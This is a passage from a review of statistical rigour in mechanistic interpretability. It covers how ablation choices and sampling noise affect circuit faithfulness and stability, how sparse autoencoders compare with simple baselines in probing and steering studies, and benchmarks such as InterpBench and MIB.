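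The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a task needs 50 specific connections and each has a 90% chance of being in a random circuit, all 50 will be present only about 0.5% of the time. Most large random circuits therefore lack an important connection. Still, the result shows that these circuits are better than a random selection.

The second of the easier tests compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random connections. All four circuits mattered more than connections outside them. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from altered prompts, though not when they were zeros. Replacing every activation with those from an altered prompt produces the model's ordinary output on that prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations creates a mixture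 of two prompts that the model would never normally process. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

### The ablation method is part of the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already traced this kind of problem to the ablation method. They identified six choices that define an ablation:

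- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the original activation
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a working run or repair a failing one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two made all six choices the same way. Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

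These choices change what the circuit has to do. If the replacements are zeros, for example, the circuit has to supply the sentence's grammar as well as the right name. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects both the circuit and the researcher's method.

Later studies have confirmed this and measured how large the effect can be. For example, the indirect object circuit's recovery falls from 95.6% to 64.4% with another kind of replacement. Makou and colleagues tested circuits made of connections in two ways. The strict way keeps only the connections in the circuit, while the lenient way keeps every outgoing connection of any component the circuit uses. The lenient way raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

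A confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of ablation method. With enough prompts, one researcher could report a score of 95.6% and another 64.4%, each with a margin of error of half a point, and both would be right about their own method. Reporting the score under several ablation methods is therefore more informative than running one method on many more prompts.

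### How much a circuit changes with the data

The tests so far take a circuit as given. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined whether the search would find the same circuit again. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, on three tasks: indirect objects, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb.

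When the effect of a single connection in GPT-2 small was measured exactly on each prompt, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With the fast approximations that most circuit searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

Averaging over many prompts removes most of the noise. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, it would be about 5% of the average for the exact effects and 10% or more for the approximations. The noise matters more in the next step, when the search keeps the connections with the largest averages and discards the rest. A 5% error hardly changes a connection's estimated importance, but it can easily move the connection across the cut-off.

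To measure the effect on whole circuits, the team used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, with replacement, until they had a new dataset, which contained some prompts several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times, ran the complete search on each dataset, and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits:

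$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have this score if they shared about 72. The results for each model and task were as follows, with the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's in brackets:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
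| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The error rates matter as much as the overlaps, because a search can repeatedly find the same inaccurate circuit. In four of the eight cases, the circuit disagreed with the model on at least 66% of prompts, which made it a bad explanation regardless of its stability. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits were about as stable as GPT-2's indirect object circuit but far less accurate.

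Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more, with an average Jaccard index of 0.790, and those from paraphrased prompts averaged 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. This is uncertain because the conditions seem to differ in other ways. The paraphrased prompts don't cover subject-verb agreement. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect object task, the error rate was 66% with resampled prompts and 15% with newly generated ones, a larger difference than resampling alone should cause.

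The choice of method mattered even more than the data. The team ran seven versions of the search on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. Six of the circuits had error rates of 19% or 20%, yet one of those six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit. This fits the multiverse study's finding that defensible choices lead to conflicting claims.

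The 330 greater-than circuits that the team found with different settings varied, but they also had some connections in common. Only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 possible connections appeared in any of the circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. The Jaccard index treats all connections alike, so it cannot distinguish circuits that share a stable set of connections and differ in the rest from circuits that vary throughout.

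Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index from at least 100 resamples, and suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They describe this threshold as tentative and do not derive it. Only one of the eight cases above reaches it. The threshold is much harder for small circuits to meet. Two circuits of 100 connections pass if they share at least 89 (89/111 = 0.80), but two circuits of six connections that share five score only 5/7, or 0.71. Some of the Llama circuits for the indirect object task had only six or seven connections, so replacing a single connection would have brought their score below 0.8.

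### Different circuits for the same computation

A low Jaccard index shows that another team might name different connections, but the first team could still be right about how the model works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study of copying common and rare tokens, is the best evidence for this.

Makou and colleagues ran the search three times for each group of tokens, with new prompts each time. Even within a group, the circuits differed in structure but performed the same computation. Looking only at the overlap between circuits could have led someone to conclude wrongly that the search was useless or that the model copies common and rare words in different ways.

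The team distinguished these possibilities with a transfer test, running each circuit on the tokens it hadn't come from. If the model had a special mechanism for rare words, a circuit derived from rare words should do better on them than one derived from common words. The team found no reliable advantage of this kind.

A null result like this is convincing only if the test could have found a difference. Makou and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the team's procedure detected the difference. Second, they calculated the smallest advantage that the transfer test would detect 80% of the time, which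 was between 0.013 and 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The test therefore rules out a large specialised mechanism but not a tiny one, and it doesn't cover specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

The study also makes the 0.561 harder to interpret. The variance study used attribution methods, which estimate each connection's importance separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. Makou and colleagues found that one of these methods, EAP-IG, could leave disconnected pieces that don't form a working circuit on their copying task. In the larger models, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method that removes connections one at a time, recovered 79–99%. Some of the instability may therefore come from using methods that do badly on these models. But Méloux and colleagues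 argue that any search that averages over prompts and then applies a cut-off will be unstable, and the ACDC circuits also varied.

The two papers are compatible if researchers are careful about what they claim. To claim that 40 particular connections carry out a task, researchers need to show high overlap between the connections found across resamples. The claim that a model copies rare and common words in the same way can be true even when that overlap is low, but researchers need a transfer test to support it. As a practical compromise, Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

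### Checking the results as they arrive

Standard tests assume that researchers choose the number of prompts in advance. Many instead run a few hundred, look at the result, and decide whether to continue. Each look adds another chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the overall false positive rate is about 14%.

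Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers intervals that remain valid however often researchers look and whenever they stop. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of the gap between two names that patching restores. For a sample size fixed in advance, a standard interval extends on either side of the average by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tests and $\delta$ is the permitted error rate. With 2,000 tests and an error rate of 5%, this is 0.030. To allow for repeated looks, the simplest version divides the 5% among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th look a share of

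$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ even if the researcher never stops. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta_n$ in the first formula widens the interval to 0.070, so being able to look at the results at any time more than doubles the margin of error.

A second version is much more efficient when the scores vary little. It works like a gambler betting against the claim that the true average is $m$. The gambler starts with one unit, and after each score $Y_t$ the total is multiplied by $1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)$, where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. If the average really is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So when the total reaches 20, the researcher can reject $m$ with an error rate of at most 5%, no matter how many times they checked.

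Suppose a researcher wants to show that a circuit's average recovery is above 0.90, and every prompt gives a recovery of 0.97. With a bet of 0.5, each prompt multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.07, or 1.035, so the money passes 20 times the starting amount after 88 prompts. In Asiaee's experiments on the indirect object task, circuits with average recoveries of 0.96 to 0.97 needed between 102 and 118 prompts. With the simpler interval, three of the five circuits needed nearly 2,000, and the other two hadn't passed by then.

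Researchers who find a failure usually want to look for more like it, which would bias the average. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by how often it should have appeared, divided by how often the researcher chose it. If a type of intervention makes up 10% of the intended tests but 20% of the actual ones, each test of that type counts half. Researchers can then look for failures and still report a fair average, though the method doesn't always need fewer tests. In one experiment on a compressed image classifier, it took 131 tests to confirm a high score, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling.

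### When the measured quantity is the wrong one

Asiaee's results also show that a precise score can be weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A circuit with three heads recovered 96.4% of the model's behaviour and one with 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both passed the 0.90 threshold after little more than 100 prompts. But the three heads are name movers, which depend on earlier heads to determine which name to copy. Patching in their activations from a working run supplies the result of that earlier work. The high score therefore correctly measures how much behaviour these heads can restore, but gives almost no evidence about whether they contain the whole mechanism.

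P-values and confidence intervals cannot reveal that a researcher measured the wrong quantity, because they describe only the quantity measured. A larger sample makes the wrong result look more convincing by narrowing the interval around it. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a causal quantity reliably from establishing that it captures the structure of interest, and claims to do only the first.

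Sparse autoencoders are a hard case for all of these tools. Heap and colleagues found that features from random transformers often score about as well as features from trained ones. A test against computational nulls would show that these scores are poor evidence that the network had learned the features. That is useful, but it is less clear what researchers should do next.

To learn whether training matters, researchers have to compare networks rather than test more features from the same one. All the features of one autoencoder come from the same network and the same training run, so 10,000 features from one random network count as a single null. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, and treating each as an independent observation could make even a trivial difference in average scores look highly significant.

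A non-significant result would be just as easy to misread, as evidence that trained and random networks have the same kinds of features. A test based on the range of tokens that each feature responds to might still separate the networks easily. Heap and colleagues noticed this difference in range in their data, so a confirmatory test would need new models.

A random network is also an imperfect null. If Heap and colleagues' charitable explanation is right, some features of a random network are accurate, and a trained network may have similar features for the same reason. Matching the null would then show only that a feature didn't require training.

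## Baselines

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that a finding depends on training, but not that the method behind it was worth using. To show that, researchers need to compare it with a baseline, a simpler method given the same task and budget. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature separates angry emails from calm ones far better than any feature from 20 random networks. It has passed a test against computational nulls, but if counting words like "unacceptable" separates the emails even better, the feature does worse than the baseline and isn't needed for sorting them.

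*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses "baseline" to mean a null rather than a rival method when it compares SAEs with "random baselines".

Sharkey and colleagues make the main argument for baselines in their review of open problems. Researchers can test an explanation by using it for an engineering goal, such as removing an unwanted behaviour from a model. The review sets a higher standard, that the method should be competitive with relevant alternatives on real tasks that were not chosen to favour it. Otherwise, they argue, researchers will drift towards methods that work only on simple tasks in the best case. They add that few studies had met this standard, and that interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in those that tried.

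Success on a task is weaker evidence for an explanation when a crude baseline does equally well, because the task didn't require insight into the network.

### Probing with sparse autoencoders

In early 2025, three teams applied this standard to SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared ordinary probes, which use the model's activations directly, with SAE probes, which use only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differs most between the two classes. They expected the SAE probes to do better when the training data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to fit noise.

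The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, each with ten settings. To mimic a practitioner choosing a method, the team tried every available one, kept whichever did best on validation data, and measured it once on test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the final score. This procedure avoids the common mistake of training probes on many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score.

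With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the problem harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They unbalanced the classes, down to 5% of one and 95% of the other.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested on prompts that differed systematically from the training prompts.

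SAE probes gave no meaningful overall improvement in any of these conditions. In the last two, the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data would have misled the practitioner. In one failure, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is guessing, but 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

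Researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that a weak baseline was partly responsible. The SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and the baseline used the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations, which works poorly because single coordinates rarely mean anything. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole text and restricted the baselines to the last token, SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure dropped to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

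*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the project's promising results vanished whenever the team "tried hard to find a strong baseline method". Still, weak baselines can't explain every positive result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that SAE probing studies also differ in which features they select, how they combine tokens and which classifier they train, so their differing results don't necessarily contradict each other.

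### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. It took 500 concepts from existing labels for SAE features of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote training texts, and the supervised methods got 144 labelled examples.

For steering, each method had to work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

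$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "bridge bridge bridge". Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best for each concept on half of the instructions, and measured it on the other half. These are the averages over two models and two layers in each:

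| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own supervised direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
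| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The SAE features with matching labels detected concepts far better than guessing but worse than word counts, which don't use the model's activations. Word counts probably benefited from the artificial texts, since a language model asked to write about a concept tends to use predictable words.

Much of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the training examples instead of the labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, and they acknowledge that automatic labelling explains part of the SAEs' poor results. But the new features were slightly worse for steering than the old ones. The difference between detection and steering was greater for the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering.

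### Google DeepMind's decision

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". In an earlier update, the team had named two main goals, which were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the basic science of SAEs.

In their own experiment, they trained probes to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). They then tested the probes on other datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to generalise better, because it would rely on concepts like danger and violence rather than accidental patterns in the training data.

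An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. Probes on five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations improved the results but didn't close the gap.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect: the linear probe was trained on data that the SAE had helped them clean. They noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so the team removed this and other accidental differences before training the probe. Without the SAE, the probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on new data.

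The team also based its decision on the studies by Kantamneni and Wu, a failed attempt to use SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and how hard it was to find convincing cases where SAEs beat baselines. It still considered SAEs useful for investigating mysterious failures.

### Two replies to AxBench

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. Some features mostly detect things in the input, while others mostly influence the output, and few do both. Steering with a feature that responds to the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at a high strength. Steering with a feature associated with hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

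To find the second kind, the researchers strengthen a feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with it become more likely. They then discard features with low scores on this check. These were the steering scores on the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
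| SAE (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues attribute a two- to threefold improvement to filtering. That is roughly right relative to AxBench's score, but relative to their own unfiltered run, filtering multiplied the score by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain appeared before any filtering, so that part must come from something else in the new set-up.

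The filter also removes concepts from the SAE's average, because each discarded feature stands for one concept. The scores for LoRA and prompting still cover all 500 concepts. If the remaining concepts are easier for every method, the table understates the gap between SAEs and the other methods.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their own questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For every pair of a feature and a tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on the posts predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with a weak effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs in each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench.

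The experiments don't fully support the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Prompting still scored highest overall. Jørgensen and Hansen tested prompting on their new concepts, and its scores rose too, perhaps because "baseball" is a simpler target than many of AxBench's labels. They didn't rerun LoRA on the new concepts and instead used its score on AxBench's original ones. LoRA might also have improved on the easier concepts, so the claim that SAEs match it remains untested.

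### Which difference mattered

Feature selection has the best evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their existing labels and got scores close to AxBench's. Features chosen by their procedure did better than these even when they kept the old labels. (It is hard to reconcile the low scores for random features with the unfiltered run by Arad and colleagues, which scored well above AxBench.)

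Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why it is easy to select the wrong features. Researchers usually pick features by how their activity varies with a behaviour across ordinary prompts. But an intervention can push activations in directions that never occur on ordinary prompts, so observing the model on those prompts isn't enough to determine how it will respond. In one example, picked after the main analysis, the model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

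The remedy is to estimate the intervention's effect from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations. Across four combinations of model and SAE, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for probes. This probably explains why choosing features with labelled examples improved detection scores on AxBench but not steering scores.

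Tuning is a less convincing explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature and wrote that AxBench had used one value for all of them, but Wu and colleagues say that in AxBench they chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions and more strengths, which should make their choice more reliable.

Even with careful tuning, it isn't obvious what it means for two interventions to be equally strong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* by comparing SAE interventions with each other. An SAE describes an activation by a "code", which lists how active each feature is. Different procedures can produce different codes from the same set of features. The team built patches from two kinds of code and used them to switch a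 model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". They matched the patches' strength in two ways, by the size of the change to the activations and by how much the patch changed the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary.

On 304 new inputs, the reference patches switched the verb 175 times. Alternative patches of equal size failed to switch it in 11 of those cases and switched it in one case where the reference patches did not. Patches with an equal effect on the predictions agreed with the reference every time. Researchers could report that the two codes behave identically or that they sometimes disagree, depending on whether they define strength by effect on the predictions or by size. Neither definition is always better, since matching the size separately at each token position gave the closest agreement on a small set of sentences about "himself" and "herself". Matching by predictions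 requires running the model on the test input first, so the team treats it as a diagnostic.

The study doesn't compare SAEs with prompting or LoRA, so it doesn't settle which side was right about AxBench. But it shows that a comparison at a single steering strength can depend on an arbitrary choice. AxBench partly avoids this problem by also plotting, across a range of strengths, how well the answers include the concept against how well they follow the instruction.

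### What makes a baseline fair

The dispute over SAEs suggests several requirements:

- **The same test items.** Researchers who discard concepts that their own method handles badly should rerun the rivals on the ones that remain.
- **The same information.** If a rival gets labelled examples, the new method should be able to use them too, as AxBench allowed when choosing features.
- **The same effort.** Each method needs comparable tuning, with every choice made on data outside the test set.
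- **A stated match.** Researchers should say what they held equal and where they failed. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an SAE to a model of disease histories, reports that its SAE used 18.3 active features on average and its rivals about 14. It therefore makes no claim to be better at equal sparsity.
- **A relevant rival.** The baseline should be the best method that someone with the same goal would otherwise use.

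Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts. That training is no reason to exclude prompting when the goal is to make a model write about baseball. But a prompt can't show whether a particular feature causes the model to write about baseball, so prompting isn't a relevant baseline for that question.

The costs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and supervised methods are hard to equalise, because an SAE is expensive to train but supplies thousands of features, while a supervised method needs new examples for each concept. Those examples can be cheap. Wu and colleagues put the cost of an artificial example at less than $0.00006, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140, not counting the cost of training on them. A greater limitation of supervised methods is that someone has to name the concepts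 first.

### When there is no obvious rival

The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defends SAEs on the grounds that linear probes require researchers to specify a concept in advance. In the negative studies, researchers specified a concept and tested whether a method could detect it or steer with it. The successes the paper cites are mostly searches for concepts that nobody had specified, such as what makes people click on a headline. Researchers can train a linear probe for "surprise" only if they have already thought of surprise.

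This distinction fits the evidence well, but discovery still needs baselines. Researchers can also cluster the texts, search them by meaning, or ask a language model to propose patterns. In a comment on the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reports that semantic search was a good baseline in an auditing game, in which investigators look for a hidden problem in a model. One of the post's co-authors also thinks it is unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need access to the model's internals.

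Hindsight can bias these comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to discover that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This showed that a probe could reveal the same flaw, but by then they knew what to look for. A fairer test would plant flaws in a dataset and give separate teams the same number of hours to find them, some with an SAE and some without.

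Sometimes a new method's only advantage is that it needs less information, so its baselines should be limited to the same information. Marks describes a technique called SHIFT, which removes a classifier's reliance on gender when predicting someone's profession, without any data labelled for gender. A later baseline that also used no gender labels just deleted gendered words, and it did well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones.

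### Whether a losing explanation can still be true

Marks also objected to treating the probing results as evidence against SAEs. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. If they don't, a probe restricted to a few SAE features might generalise no better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE broke activations down perfectly into meaningful features.

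Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe with plenty of data should do at least as well on the originals. An SAE's loss in that setting is therefore weak evidence about whether its features are real. The experiments with scarce or noisy data are more informative, because the researchers had a reason to predict that SAEs would win them.

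Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, replied that if SAEs are justified by their practical use, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but he took the clear gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because they were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. He added that the probing result was only one of several reasons he changed his mind.

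Nanda's reply justifies a change in research priorities, but it doesn't fully answer Marks. In the post, the team admits it had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Losing to a baseline shows that a method isn't the best available tool for a task, but it doesn't refute the claim that a feature represents harmful intent. To refute that, researchers would need to test the feature, for example by checking whether it activates on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

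## Shared benchmarks

AxBench, which scored several methods on the same 500 concepts in the same way, is an example of a benchmark.

Most machine learning researchers rely on benchmarks to catch mistakes. If a new image classifier doesn't label more test photographs correctly than earlier ones, they drop it, however convincing the theory behind it. They can work quickly and with loose statistics because benchmark scores soon show which ideas fail. Interpretability has no such score for how well someone has understood a network, so a misleading method can stay popular until a follow-up study refutes it, as happened with saliency maps. On this argument, interpretability researchers who work the same way lack this safeguard, so they need stricter methods.

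A shared benchmark for interpretability needs correct answers to score methods against. People can say what is in a photograph, but the true mechanism of a trained network is usually unknown. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor and got plausible results that missed how the chip works. They could tell because engineers had designed the chip, so its mechanism was already known.

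Designers of interpretability benchmarks can't be sure which algorithm a network has learned through ordinary training. They can force it to learn a known algorithm instead, but the resulting network may be unlike the ones researchers care about.

### Networks with a planted circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers whose circuits they had specified in advance, nearly all of them based on programs compiled with Tracr. Tracr's own networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to work in the same way.

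They assigned each part of the blueprint to a part of the new network. During training, they patched matching parts of both with activations from another input and penalised the new network if its output differed from the blueprint's. Components outside the circuit could still help compute the answer, so they also patched those components and penalised any change in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until each one passed every check of both kinds on validation data.

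Each method ranks a network's connections by how likely they are to belong to the planted circuit. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the 16 main networks, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons on a few tasks had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP-IG, which is faster because it relies on gradients, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Its simpler predecessor, EAP, did poorly.

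The artificial training may have affected this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, which could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did badly. A method that fails for this reason could still work well on other networks, which weakens their argument that InterpBench is a "worst-case analysis", in which any method that fails on these simple networks will also fail on large ones.

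When the team replaced activations with zeros, components outside the planted circuits also affected the output. The team suggests that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but notes that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

*Pando* (2026) tests whether an interpretability tool adds anything to watching a model's behaviour. It fine-tunes a language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, following a decision tree its designers chose. An AI agent sees ten of the model's decisions, with or without the tool's output, and has to predict the rest. The designers know which fields matter but not where in the network the rule is, so *Pando* can't score a circuit's individual connections.

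### Agreed scores on ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, uses ordinary language models and has no list of correct components. Its designers describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field", and the two goals they chose are finding the circuit for a task and finding where a model represents a particular variable. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. Researchers can practise on public data, but the official score comes from a private test set.

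In the circuit track, the evaluators replace everything outside a circuit with activations from an altered prompt and compute

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

where $m$ is the gap in logits between the right answer and the answer to the altered prompt. A faithfulness $f$ of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Each entry contains circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and two scores summarise them:

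- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the average of $f$ across sizes. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (circuit-model distance) is the average distance between $f$ and 1, in either direction. Lower is better.

If one method's circuits match the model exactly at every size, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0. A second method whose circuits have twice the model's gap at half the sizes and no gap at the rest also has a CPR of 1, but its CMD is 1.

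In the other track, researchers try to find, for example, the part of an activation that represents a city's continent. They submit a function that rewrites the activation as a list of features, and they identify which features represent the continent. The evaluators run the model on "Paris is on the continent of", replace those features with those from a prompt about Tokyo, and check whether the answer becomes "Asia". The score is the percentage of swaps that change the output as predicted.

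Among the methods tested in the MIB paper, EAP-IG was generally the best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions from examples, was the best at finding variables. On the continent task with Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 75 across layers. Selecting SAE features scored 64, below the 68 for selecting individual neurons, and swapping the whole activation scored 53.

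### The shared task and the 2026 leaders

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the variable track. One circuit team averaged the importance scores from several search methods and got the best CPR scores, including 2.43 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team did especially well on CMD by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the prompts. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was a clear winner, because the best one depended on the metric.

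The two metrics conflict more than is apparent from the results table, which lists the averaging method with a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on the same task and model. The same circuits can't have both scores, because if $f$ averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The method must have produced one set of circuits that performs the task very strongly and another that closely matches the model.

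In the variable track, the entrants improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions, which raised the score for continents in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible functions can find variables the model doesn't represent, as can happen when unrestricted matching is applied to random networks. The entrants' simpler function did about as well as their more flexible one, which slightly eases this concern.

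The leaderboard stayed open, and the top score has since risen a lot. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of a model's components. At each step they pick a circuit size at random and adjust the ranking so that a circuit of that many top components does the task better. In September 2026 their method was first, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

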